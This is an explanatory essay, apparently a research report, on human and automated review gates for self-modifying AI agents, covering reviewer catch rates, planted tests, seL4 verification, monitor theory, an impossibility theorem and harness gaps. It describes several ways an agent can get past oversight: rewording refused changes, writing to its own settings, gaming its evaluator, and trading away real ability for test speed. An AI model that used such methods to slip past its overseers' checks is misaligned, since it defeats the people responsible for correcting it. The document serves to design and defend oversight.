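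Even a reviewer with plenty of time misses many problems. In an experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience reviewed small programs of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had planted 48 problems across 12 programs, ranging from logic errors to misleading documentation. Developers working without help found a median of 50% of the problems in a program and took 42 minutes on average. Few of these problems were dangerous, so the result may not apply exactly to harmful changes, but the developers knew they were reviewing code and had no other reviews waiting.

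Reviewers may scrutinize code from an AI agent less closely. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions in which developers worked with an AI assistant, and only two participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed its checks, and sometimes passed them despite a defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Most harmful self-modifications that reach a reviewer would be silent, because automated tests would already have stopped the ones that fail visibly.

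Anthropic ran by far the largest test of approvals. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to describe a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates come from different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways.

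Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed. An engineer protecting her own company's systems should do better than 13.6%. But these commands were short and plainly dangerous, while a harmful line in a new prompt may look like sensible advice.

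Harmful changes are also rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Research on warnings is more encouraging. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined over 25 million browser security warnings. People ignored about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Fatigue therefore depends partly on what the warning is about and how it looks.

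In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents said that if they were still unsure about a pull request, they were more likely to withhold approval if an AI had written it than if a human had. They also said they put more weight on independent reasoning than on tests or explanations before approving. These are self-reports, and the experiments suggest that this kind of review is harder to do than to describe. Nobody seems to have measured how often engineers catch harmful changes that an agent proposes to itself. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists automation bias and fatigue among reviewers of AI-written code as subjects for future controlled studies.

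### The catch-rate arithmetic

Suppose the bug-fixing agent makes 200 proposals a week, 1% of them are harmful, and the engineer catches 80% of the harmful ones. Let *N* be the number of proposals, *h* the harmful share and *m* = 1 − *c* the miss rate, here 0.2. The expected number of harmful changes that pass each week is:

- One reviewer: *Nhm* = 200 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.4.
- Two reviewers who miss independently: *Nhm*² = 200 × 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.08.
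- Two reviewers whose misses have correlation *ρ* = 0.5: *Nh*[*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)] = 200 × 0.01 × (0.04 + 0.08) = 0.24.

Over a year, that comes to about 21 missed harmful changes with one reviewer, four with two independent reviewers, and 12 with two reviewers whose misses have a correlation of 0.5. Misses correlate when some changes are hard for everyone to judge. At that correlation, the second reviewer misses 60% of the harmful changes that the first one missed, instead of 20%.

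Each reviewer needs *Nt* to read *N* proposals, where *t* is the time per proposal. At 30 minutes each, 200 proposals a week take 100 hours, which is full-time work for two and a half engineers. A second review of every proposal takes another 100 hours.

An 80% catch rate is optimistic given the experiments. The table keeps the other assumptions and changes only that rate.

| Catch rate | One reviewer | Two, independent | Two, correlation 0.5 |
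|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (assumed above) | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 50% (planted code problems) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 13.6% (dangerous commands) | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.61 |

A second reviewer prevents most of the remaining harm if the reviewers are attentive, but makes very little difference if they are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. A company should therefore find out how good its first reviewer is before paying for another.

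The formulas count a clumsy instruction and a disastrous one as equally harmful, leave out the useful changes that reviewers refuse by mistake, and treat each proposal separately, although two changes that are harmless alone can do harm together. They also hold the catch rate constant as the load grows, but an engineer with 40 hours for 200 proposals has 12 minutes for each, and she won't catch as much in 12 minutes as in 30.

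Two omissions matter especially for self-modification. First, the agent may resubmit a refused change in different words. If the engineer judges each version afresh and has an 80% chance of catching a harmful change each time, the change has about an even chance of passing within three attempts. Second, a harmful change that passes alters the agent that writes the next proposals, so the share of harmful proposals may rise over time. A gate can reduce the first problem by showing the engineer earlier refusals of similar changes, but the second requires rollback.

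### Smaller changes and risk tiers

An engineer can judge a ten-line change more thoroughly than a two-hundred-line one in the same time, but at the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Smaller changes also mean more approvals. If the agent splits each of its 200 proposals into three, the engineer has 600 decisions to make, and more prompts seemed to wear down Anthropic's testers. Each piece may also look harmless when the whole change is not. Asking for one purpose per proposal is more sensible than asking for the fewest possible lines. It also makes sense to have somebody read the agent's whole configuration from time to time, which takes a few more hours.

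Risk tiers save time by focusing review on the changes most likely to do harm. Suppose the top tier contains 40 of the 200 proposals and 80% of the harmful ones. The engineer spends an hour on each proposal in the top tier and seven and a half minutes on each of the other 160, for a total of 60 hours. If she catches 90% of the harmful changes in the top tier and 30% of those in the bottom tier, an average of 0.44 harmful changes pass each week, almost as good as the 0.40 that pass when she spends 100 hours. But if the top tier contains only half of the harmful changes, 0.80 pass. These catch rates are only illustrative, but the example shows how much the result depends on sorting the proposals correctly.

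Whoever or whatever assigns the tiers is therefore part of the trusted computing base, and the agent shouldn't assign them. The size of a change is a poor guide to its tier, since a one-word change to a setting can matter more than a page of new instructions. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tests AI review agents on bug detection to find the kinds of changes and repositories in which they fail, so that companies know where they need human reviewers. A company could sort self-modifications similarly, but it would need a record of past mistakes.

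### Review aids from outside the agent

An automated reviewer can point out problems the engineer missed, as long as it doesn't just repeat the agent's account of the change. It should run on a different model, follow instructions the agent can't edit, and work from the frozen files. Anthropic found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website, bugs that good engineers had let through.

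People and models also tend to notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared human reviews of 179 pull requests with ChatGPT's reviews of the same code. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the human reviewers' points, and about 40% of the additional problems it raised were meaningful. Those are a useful addition to a human review, but the engineer has to discard the rest.

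Plausible comments are a poor reason to choose a review aid. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tests AI reviewers against known defects, and the best of them caught about a third. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the defects, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. The paper concludes that such tools should assist human reviewers, not decide what to merge. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), which examines whether one company's model should review another's code, uses a similarly strict standard by measuring whether the final program is more correct than the first draft.

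An aid's verdict can also be less useful than its comments. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) describes tests of Claude models on plausible but wrong patches. In 163 cases, the model passed the patch even though its comments included a specific concern about how the patch worked. In 106 cases, its comments included no concern. The model may have treated the behaviour in question as not required. If the gate showed the engineer only "passed", she wouldn't learn of the concern.

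The timing of the aid matters too. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, some developers received a review by GPT-4 before they started their own. GPT-4's review identified 42% of the planted problems on average, yet these developers found a median of 50%, the same as developers without help. They mostly concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had mentioned and found little else. The researchers recommend showing the automated review only after the person has finished reviewing. Working in that order doesn't save time, and checking the automated comments adds some. Developers who had the GPT-4 review took 56 minutes on average, compared with 42 for those without it, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

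### A second reviewer

Separation of duty already prevents the author of a change from approving it. A second reviewer makes it less likely that an honest mistake gets through, but helps less when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. This is more likely if they rely on the same explanation, or if the second can see that the first has already approved. The gate should therefore hide each decision until both have voted. It also helps to choose reviewers with different knowledge, such as one who maintains the agent and one who works in security. A second review adds another 100 hours of work a week in the example and makes every change wait longer, so most companies would probably require it only for the top tier.

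Anthropic's experiment is one of the few to measure overlapping misses, though between people and a classifier. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of those 116, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too. Adding a person to the classifier reduced missed commands from 116 to 110.

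A company with two reviewers can also estimate how many harmful changes both miss. If one reviewer catches *a* harmful changes, the other catches *b*, and both catch *k* of the same ones, the estimated total is *ab*/*k*. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate fish populations by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch. But the formula assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent. Applied to Anthropic's figures, it gives 937 × 143 / 137, or about 978 dangerous commands. The testers and the classifier caught 943 between them, so the estimate implies that both missed 35, when they actually missed 110. A company using this method would think its reviewers were much better than they are, and the error is visible here only because Anthropic knew the true total.

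### Planted test changes

A company can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting harmful changes and counting how many they refuse. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. Somebody outside the reviewing team writes proposals that look like the agent's, each with a known defect, and mixes them with real ones. The enforcement part must refuse to deploy the planted ones even if an engineer approves them. It can recognize them using a list of their hashes, which neither the agent nor the reviewers can read.

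Measuring a reviewer's catch rate takes time. If she sees *n* planted changes, the standard error of her measured catch rate *c* is √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*). With 50 planted changes and a catch rate of 80%, that is about 5.7 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 69% and 91%. At four planted changes a week, the company would need about three months and 25 hours of the engineer's reading time, plus the time to invent 50 convincing defects. It should spread the planted changes across the day and the queue, because a catch rate measured on Monday morning is weak evidence of the rate on Friday afternoon.

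Planted changes may also keep reviewers more alert. Planting four a week would raise the share of harmful changes the engineer sees from 1% to about 3%, and Wolfe's volunteers missed fewer targets when targets were more common. But engineers would probably also refuse more harmless changes. Some will resent the tests, particularly if managers use the results to rank them rather than to set a reasonable workload.

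The results apply only to the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant. An engineer who catches every planted deletion of a safety check may still miss an instruction that slowly makes the agent less careful. The company can reduce this gap, but not eliminate it, by adding disguised copies of harmful changes that got past review earlier. A measured catch rate is much better than assuming that a signature means somebody has read the change, but it doesn't meet Anderson's requirement for tests whose completeness is assured.

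Once the company knows how the catch rate falls as the queue grows, it can limit the queue. Proposals can wait, so the gate can accept 40 a week and ask the agent to choose its best. At 30 minutes each, these take the engineer 20 hours. If 1% are still harmful and she catches 80% of them, an average of 0.08 harmful changes pass each week. Two independent reviewers reading all 200 proposals would let the same number through but take ten times as many hours. The company loses any improvements the other 160 proposals would have made.

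## Can the gate be verified, and what can it decide?

Anderson's third requirement is complete analysis, which nobody can do for an engineer but researchers have done for short programs. The best-known example, the seL4 operating-system kernel, has under 10,000 lines of code and took many person-years to verify. The software behind an ordinary review gate is far larger, so a company can realistically verify only the enforcement part, proving that nothing deploys without a valid approval of that exact version. It is much harder to determine whether the approved changes are improvements. A theorem published in October 2026 shows that no automated gate can accept all the real improvements and nothing else.

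### What it cost to verify a kernel

A kernel has full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can defeat every other protection. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished proving that the C code of the seL4 kernel always behaves as a formal specification requires. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues use one line of C to show why tests weren't enough: `if (x < y) z = x/y else z = y/x`. Two tests, *x* = 4, *y* = 2 and *x* = 8, *y* = 16, run both halves of the line without error. But if *x* is 0 and *y* is −1, the program divides by zero. Any tester would think of zero here, but in a large program nobody can be sure of having thought of every case. A proof covers every possible input, which is about as close as anyone has come to the assured completeness that Anderson wanted.

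The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Designing and programming it took about two and a half person-years. The proof took about 20, including nine spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues expected the proof of a second kernel to take only six person-years. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the work, the proof covers 7,500 of the C lines and is 200,000 lines long.

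The last stage of this effort, which compared the C code with a detailed design, uncovered 160 bugs. Testing, early use and automated analysis had found only 16 of them. The seL4 project reports that in the more than 15 years since then, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code, although people have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. This is the project's own account, but outsiders can check the code because it is open source.

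Those defects matter because the proof assumes that the unverified parts work. The researchers originally assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code were correct. On some processors, an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output, so nobody has to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, including that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the processor's caches are managed correctly, and that attached devices don't overwrite the kernel's memory.

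The proofs also cover only some versions of the kernel. In 2024, the seL4 project listed 18 of 32 configurations as verified, and by mid-2026 it had announced a correctness proof on RISC-V processors for the version that handles tasks of differing importance. But *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) still listed multicore verification as in progress that July. A company that runs its gate on an ordinary multicore server therefore can't yet claim the full guarantee.

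Changing verified code also takes a lot of work. Klein and colleagues added a simple system call in a day and adjusted the proof in less than a week. Another feature changed less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel and required about a person-year of new proof work. A company that expects to revise its rules on who approves what should therefore keep those rules in a separate file that the verified program reads.

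*A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) attributes the large effort this method requires to writing proofs by hand. That may be changing. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel. A proof by an AI agent is as good as any other if a reliable proof checker accepts it. People still have to read the specification, because even a correct proof doesn't show that the specification is right.

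### What an ordinary gate relies on

Suppose the company builds the bug-fixing agent's gate from products it already has. A repository host stores the proposals and counts the approvals. A login service identifies the engineer, who reads each change on a web page. A build system turns approved source code into a running harness. A few administrators can change the settings of all these systems. If any of the systems or administrators fails, an unapproved change may go live, so they all belong to the trusted computing base, as do the underlying operating systems and hardware.

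Nobody seems to have counted the code in such a gate, but it is certainly too much to verify. The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines. The work specific to seL4's proof took 11 person-years for 7,500 lines. At that rate, a million lines would take nearly 1,500 person-years. The true figure would probably be higher, because each new part of a program has to preserve whatever the proof relies on in the other parts. The gate also depends on its administrators, who can't be verified at all.

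*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes limiting the work of verification by having developers verify the stated guarantees of selected modules and rely on careful curation for the rest of the application. For a review gate, the module to select is the enforcement part. It holds the only credential that can write to the deployed configuration, and does little besides hashing files, checking signatures and comparing the results with a policy. It should need a few thousand lines of code at most, and programmers have already verified implementations of common hash functions and signature schemes. Designing a program for verification from the start is also easier than verifying one that has grown for years.

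### The property to prove

The company would want to prove that the enforcement part never deploys anything without a valid approval of that exact version. Let *C*ₜ be the deployed configuration after step *t*, and *H* the hash function. Whenever *C*ₜ differs from *C*ₜ₋₁, there must be an approval that meets three conditions:

- It contains *H*(*C*ₜ) as the new version and *H*(*C*ₜ₋₁) as the old one.
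- It carries enough valid signatures from people other than the author whom the policy listed as reviewers before the step.
- It had not expired, lapsed or already served for another deployment.

A rollback is the exception, since *C*ₜ may instead be an earlier version on the list of those that remain acceptable.

The proof is by induction, like that of Bell and LaPadula's theorem. People check the first configuration by hand. After that, only one instruction in the program can change the configuration, and the program reaches it only if every check has succeeded on a copy that nothing else can alter. The words "before the step" in the second condition rule out rewriting the rules and using the new ones in a single action, as System Z does.

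This proof also assumes that nobody else can write to the configuration, nobody can find two files with the same hash, the engineers keep control of their keys, and the machine works. The table shows how much of the ordinary gate's trusted computing base the company could then leave out.

| Component | What its failure could allow in an ordinary gate | Does the proved property depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
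| Repository host | An approval that nobody gave | No. It can lose a proposal but can't forge a signature |
| Login service | An impostor's approval in the engineer's name | No, if she signs with her own hardware token |
| Build system | A program that differs from the source she read | Only for compiled code, such as the harness |
| Review screen | Approval of a change she never saw | No, although it should |
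| Administrators | Deployment with the approval rule switched off | Yes, if they control the gate's machine, credential or reviewer list |
| Operating system and hardware | Almost anything | Yes, on the gate's own machine |

The property is narrow, since the proof holds even if the review screen displays the wrong text or the engineer signs without reading. Similarly, the designers of seL4 moved decisions about allocating memory out of the kernel. As Klein and colleagues explain, they then had to prove only that the mechanism works, "not that the user-level policy makes sense". They add that memory allocation is still part of the trusted computing base. The gate's trusted computing base likewise includes the engineer's judgment.

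### What a monitor can enforce by stopping things

A gate that refused every proposal would also satisfy the property, because the property only forbids things. Computer scientists call such a requirement a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens and that any violation occurs at a definite moment. Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can't enforce any other kind of property. Most reference monitors, firewalls and operating-system kernels work this way.

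The argument follows from what such a monitor can know:

1. It sees one run of the program, so the policy has to judge each run separately.
2. It can't see the future, so it can't allow a bad beginning in the hope of a good ending. If a run's beginning is unacceptable, every continuation must be unacceptable too.
3. It has to act at some point, so every violation must show after a finite number of steps.

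A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property. "No prompt deploys without a signature" meets them. "Every proposal eventually gets a decision" doesn't, because a decision may still come however long a proposal has waited. Changing "eventually" to "within two days" makes it a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it, because stopping the agent doesn't keep the two days from running out. Schneider gives the same reason for why a monitor can't guarantee access to a shared resource within a fixed time.

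A ban on letting confidential bug reports influence the agent's public comments fails the first condition. Whether a report influenced a comment depends on what the agent would have written in a different run, without the report. Monitors can only approximate the ban with a stricter rule, such as forbidding public comments once the agent has read a confidential report.

"The new prompt makes the agent better" is even harder for a monitor to check, because it compares two agents over work that neither has done yet. A disappointing week doesn't show whether the claim is true. Schneider's limit still applies to a monitor that meets Anderson's first two requirements, complete mediation and isolation from the program it watches, because Schneider assumes both. The limit doesn't cover tools that analyse a program before it runs, since they can reason about all its possible runs at once.

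### Holding a change until more is known

A monitor that can hold an action and perform it later can enforce more policies than one that can only release or stop actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proved this for a model called an edit automaton. Suppose the bug-fixing agent proposes a new tool and, separately, a prompt that tells it to use the tool, and the company wants both or neither. A monitor that can only release or stop must refuse whichever comes first, because the other may never arrive. An edit automaton holds the first, lets the agent carry on as if it had gone through, and releases both once the second is approved. Databases treat transactions in much the same way.

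Ligatti and colleagues showed that such a monitor can enforce "infinite renewal" properties, which include every safety property and some others. Under these properties, an endless run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are valid, so on a valid run the monitor always reaches another point where it can release the actions it holds. In the example, a beginning is valid if every tool in it has its prompt. If the agent always starts a new pair before finishing the last, the monitor never reaches such a point, and if it must preserve the order of actions, it holds them forever.

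Some actions can't be held for review while the agent keeps working. If a monitor only simulates sending an email, it has no genuine reply to show the agent. Self-modifications are easier to hold, because the agent can try a new prompt on a private copy of its files before anyone deploys it.

*Kairos* applies the idea to AI agents in general. The agent runs in a small virtual machine. File changes go into a staging area, and requests that would change something elsewhere wait at a proxy while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. A written policy blocks some of these effects and releases those whose important details, such as the recipient of a payment, come from a trusted source. It defers the rest to an "oracle", which can be a language model or a person. The oracle doesn't have to decide until an effect is about to become irreversible, and by then the agent's later steps may have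 shown what the effect was for.

The design guarantees that every effect passes through the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold however badly the oracle judges, so their trusted computing base contains only the monitor, the isolation layer and the host machine. Similarly, a review gate's guarantee that nothing deploys without approval doesn't depend on the engineer's judgment, but a guarantee that nothing harmful deploys does, which puts the engineer in its trusted computing base.

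The researchers tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with malicious instructions planted in the material the agent reads. A GPT-4.1 agent carried out the attacker's goal in 47.0% of cases with no defense and in 2.7% with Kairos. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. When the monitor refused everything it would otherwise have deferred, attacks succeeded about as often as they did with deferral, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its ordinary tasks. On this benchmark, the security came from the policy, and holding effects for a later decision let the agent complete its ordinary tasks again.

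When the attacker adapted to the defence, 8.8% of attacks still succeeded, though this test used a related benchmark and a weaker model. The benchmarks passed every simulated tool call to the monitor, so these attacks succeeded because the monitor decided wrongly, not because complete mediation failed. For the same reason, the benchmarks provide no evidence that every real effect would have to pass through the monitor. The researchers also ran each configuration only once and used a language model as the oracle, and nobody has shown that a person in that role would do as well.

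Holding an effect causes problems when later work depends on it. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usefulness under attack, while tasks that continued past two or more kept 62%. An agent that builds its fifth proposed prompt on four that nobody has reviewed could have a similar loss of usefulness.

Ligatti and colleagues' result also requires that a program can decide whether any finite sequence of actions is valid. A program can easily decide whether a change has a signature, but not so easily whether the change is an improvement.

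### No automated gate accepts exactly the improvements

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a program *p*. Its score, *J*(*p*), is 1 if the program stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0. Otherwise, the score is 0. A proposed replacement *q* is an improvement if *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*). The gate is a program *V* that reads *p* and *q*, always stops, and accepts or refuses the replacement. The gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement.

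Their first theorem is that no gate is both. The proof is short:

1. Suppose there is a gate *V* that is sound and complete. Let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so that *J*(*p*) = 0.
2. Let *q* be a program that runs *V* on the pair (*p*, *q*) and then does the opposite of what the verdict calls for. It outputs 0 if *V* accepts it and 1 if *V* refuses it. A standard result, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that a program can use its own description in this way.
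3. If *V* accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is no improvement, so *V* isn't sound.
4. If *V* refuses *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and is an improvement, so *V* isn't complete.

Since *V* always finishes, it must do one or the other, and either result contradicts the assumption. The paper comes with a version of the proof that readers can check by machine in the Lean 4 proof assistant.

Moser and colleagues accept that their theorem is close to a restatement of one Henry Rice proved in 1953. Rice showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Once *p* is fixed, "scores higher than *p*" is such a property. Moser and colleagues' proof adds a specific *q* that defeats the gate, and they regard this *q* as the formal counterpart of an agent that learns to satisfy its evaluator instead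 of doing its job well. Replacing "outputs 1" with a more sensible score doesn't help, because the argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as two programs can get different, comparable scores.

A company might use the gate only to find one improvement in a list of proposals, if there is one. Rice's theorem doesn't cover this easier task, but Moser and colleagues prove that it is also impossible. They construct a list with one new agent, followed by copies of the old one. The new agent outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if the gate doesn't. If the gate picks the new agent, that agent isn't an improvement, and if it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

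The theorem's practical importance is debatable. Like Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's theorem about access rights, it rules out only a method that works in every case, so a gate could still be right about every proposal it ever receives. Hardly any real proposals contain a copy of the gate and do the opposite of its verdict. A company also has a more basic problem because nobody can write down *J* for "a better bug-fixing agent", and the theorem shows that writing it down wouldn't be enough to guarantee a correct verdict on every proposal.

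### Randomised, hidden and stateful gates

The *q* in the proof works by predicting the gate's verdict, but Moser and colleagues show that making the gate unpredictable doesn't avoid the impossibility. Suppose *V* flips coins and must accept each improvement with a probability of at least 2/3, and anything else with a probability of at most 1/3. Because *V* finishes however the coins fall, there are only finitely many sequences of flips. An ordinary program could try them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least 1/2. That program would be sound and complete without flipping any coins, which the first theorem rules out.

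Hiding the gate's code from the agent makes it much harder for the agent to construct *q*. But *q* still exists, so the gate is still not right about every possible proposal. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because the agent can learn to predict the gate from its past decisions and comments. The company may still have good reason to hide some tests, since a proposal that nobody can construct does no harm. Isolating the agent completely from the gate would prevent it from constructing *q*, but without any feedback it would presumably write worse proposals.

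The same limit applies to a gate that stores earlier proposals and adjusts its standards. At any moment its memory is in a particular state, and a gate with that memory fixed is an ordinary gate with its own *q*. The limit also applies to a panel of AI reviewers, because a single program can simulate all of them and the messages they exchange.

### Bounded tests and falling scores

All these results depend on programs that may run for any length of time. If the company cares only about what an agent does within a fixed time limit, an automated gate can be exactly right. Let *J*ₜ be the score that gives a program 1 only if it outputs 1 within *T* steps. If the company also limits the number of proposals and the time for producing each one, the gate can run the old agent and every candidate for up to *T* steps and pick the first candidate that scores higher than the old agent. With 200 proposals,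 that takes at most 201 timed runs, plus the time to produce the proposals.

The earlier proof fails here because *q* would have to run the gate inside itself. The gate may run each candidate for *T* steps, so a full run of the gate takes longer than *T* steps. *q* therefore exceeds its limit and scores 0.

For agents that interact with their surroundings, this recovery holds only if there are finitely many possible actions and observations, a limit on the agent's computing time at each step, and exact probabilities for how the surroundings respond. A simulated test environment could meet these conditions, but a live bug tracker, where colleagues write whatever they like, could not.

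The gate's decisions are then exactly right about the test score, but the company may have wanted to improve something else. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the test score but lower the true score, which is the number of tasks the agent can complete given enough time. The following example uses six tasks.

| Version | Solved within the limit | Solved, but too slowly | Never solved | Test score | True score |
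|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| First update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Second update | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third update | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes the agent fast at one more task and unable to do another. The gate's test measures the gain but not the loss, because the agent had always been too slow at the lost task for it to count. In general, with 2*k* tasks, the test score rises from 0 to *k* while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*. This can happen even if the agent knows nothing about the gate and the gate applies its own standard correctly every time.

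This sequence is invented, and few companies would start with an agent that fails its whole test. Unlike *q*, though, it can't be dismissed as a trick, because test suites routinely reward speed and engineers rarely notice when they lose something they never measured. For the bug-fixing agent, the slow tasks might be the difficult bugs that need a day of investigation. An agent that learned to give up on them early would score better in every nightly test.

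Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a much longer limit. In the example, this would reveal the slow successes and make the falling score obvious. The company should compare the current agent with both the original and its immediate predecessor, since a loss of one task may look like noise but a loss of three is harder to ignore. Nobody yet knows how fast the true score can fall if the agent adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

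### Accepting only what is proved

The theorem rules out a gate that is both sound and complete, but a gate can be sound by refusing every change or complete by accepting every change. A more useful sound gate accepts a change only if it comes with a proof of improvement that a fixed program can check. Schneider had discussed a similar arrangement for ordinary software, proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys a security policy. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected reward.

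If its proof system is sound, such a gate never wrongly accepts a change, but it must refuse some good ones. A program can list every change the gate would ever accept by listing every proof. No program can list all the real improvements, because confirming that *q* beats *p* may require confirming that *p* would run forever without an answer. The gate therefore can't accept every real improvement, and Moser and colleagues conclude that it misses infinitely many.

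A gate on self-modification should err toward refusal, because wrongly refusing a good prompt usually does much less harm than wrongly accepting a bad one.

But nobody can prove that a new line in a language model's prompt will make it fix bugs better, so a gate that required such proofs would reject nearly everything the agent proposed. The company can prove narrower claims. If a memory note may contain only the location of a test file, a program can check that the file exists and that the note contains nothing else. If a proposal only removes a permission, a program can check that every permission on the new list was also on the old one. These checks show that a change stays within limits the company has already accepted, which is enough to let a program approve it, even though they don't show that the change is an improvement.

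### Does a human reviewer escape the theorem?

Moser and colleagues' theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because they apply only to procedures that a computer could carry out and that always finish. The researchers call this "a design lesson rather than a loophole". Automation alone can't guarantee the right answer, so they want some decisions to rest on something outside the automated loop.

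The exemption may be only technical. If the gate refuses any proposal that the engineer hasn't approved within two days, it always finishes. If a computer could also, in principle, simulate her brain, then she and the gate together are a procedure of the kind the theorem covers, and some *q* would defeat them. This has little practical importance, because the agent would need a working simulation of the engineer to build that *q*. It can only learn her habits from her decisions and comments, which is a reason to watch for proposals that seem written to please her.

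More importantly, a reviewer who is exempt from an impossibility theorem isn't necessarily good at the task. An engineer reading a new prompt has to predict the same open-ended behaviour that a test suite is meant to predict, usually in less time and without running anything.

The engineer's real advantage is that she doesn't have to answer the question as posed. She can notice that the nightly tests ignore difficult bugs and ask for a longer run. She can send back a proposal that changes four things and ask for one that changes only one. She can also refuse a change because she can't tell what it would do, which makes her gate cautious in the same way as one that requires proofs. Such a refusal depends on her realising that she can't tell, which the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment often didn't.

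## Where do agent harnesses fall short?

An engineer's refusal protects the company only if something enforces it. In an October 2026 study, Li and colleagues found that the harnesses of three widely used coding agents fall short of all three of Anderson's requirements. The harnesses checked some tools but not others, and in the most permissive mode they let the agents write to their own settings. The models that review risky actions also read text that came from the agents under review. Many companies would expect the harness to enforce a refusal because it already runs the agent's tool calls, but given these gaps, a company that wants a review gate should enforce it outside the harness.

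### 116 mechanisms and thirteen experiments

Processors reserve their highest privilege level, ring 0, for the core of the operating system. Ordinary programs run at a lower level and must request access to files or devices from the core. Agents have no such division. The agent's instructions, the user's request and the contents of every file it opens reach the same model, and by default whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority.

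To find out what else agents lack, Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in agents' documentation and source code and in the research literature. A list from outside the field can reveal gaps that a list of known attacks on agents would miss. For example, they noticed that agents have no trusted clock.

Eleven of the mechanisms work in agents much as they do in an operating system. The researchers classed 65 as missing and 14 as present but different in an important way, such as an activity log that the agent can rewrite. They called the other 26 "degraded", meaning that the function exists but its protection depends on the model following an instruction, or on a check that can be bypassed by another path. They consider this the most dangerous category because the system appears protected.

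Most of these verdicts, covering 84 mechanisms, rest on the researchers' reading of how agents work rather than on measurements. The thirteen experiments tested 25 mechanisms, mostly ones whose verdicts documentation couldn't settle. Sixteen results agreed with the analysis, seven refined it, and two changed a verdict from missing to degraded. That is a good record, but the researchers chose what to test partly based on what they could test safely, so the results don't show how many of the other verdicts are right.

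The experiments covered Anthropic's Claude Code (version 2.1.289), OpenAI's Codex CLI (0.160.0) and Google's Gemini CLI (0.62.0). Each has permission modes that determine what the agent may do without asking. The experiments used a default mode, an "edits" mode that gives the agent more freedom to change files, and a "bypass" mode that removes most restrictions. Every run started in a fresh container with no route to the internet. All three harnesses used the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, so any differences had to come from the harnesses and what they gave the model to work with.

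In some runs, a script made the tool calls in place of the model, which showed whether the harness would stop an action regardless of what the model did. In others, the real model decided what to do, with five runs for each combination of harness and mode. A result of five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, so the researchers say only that they saw no exception.

### Why a rule in the prompt isn't a monitor

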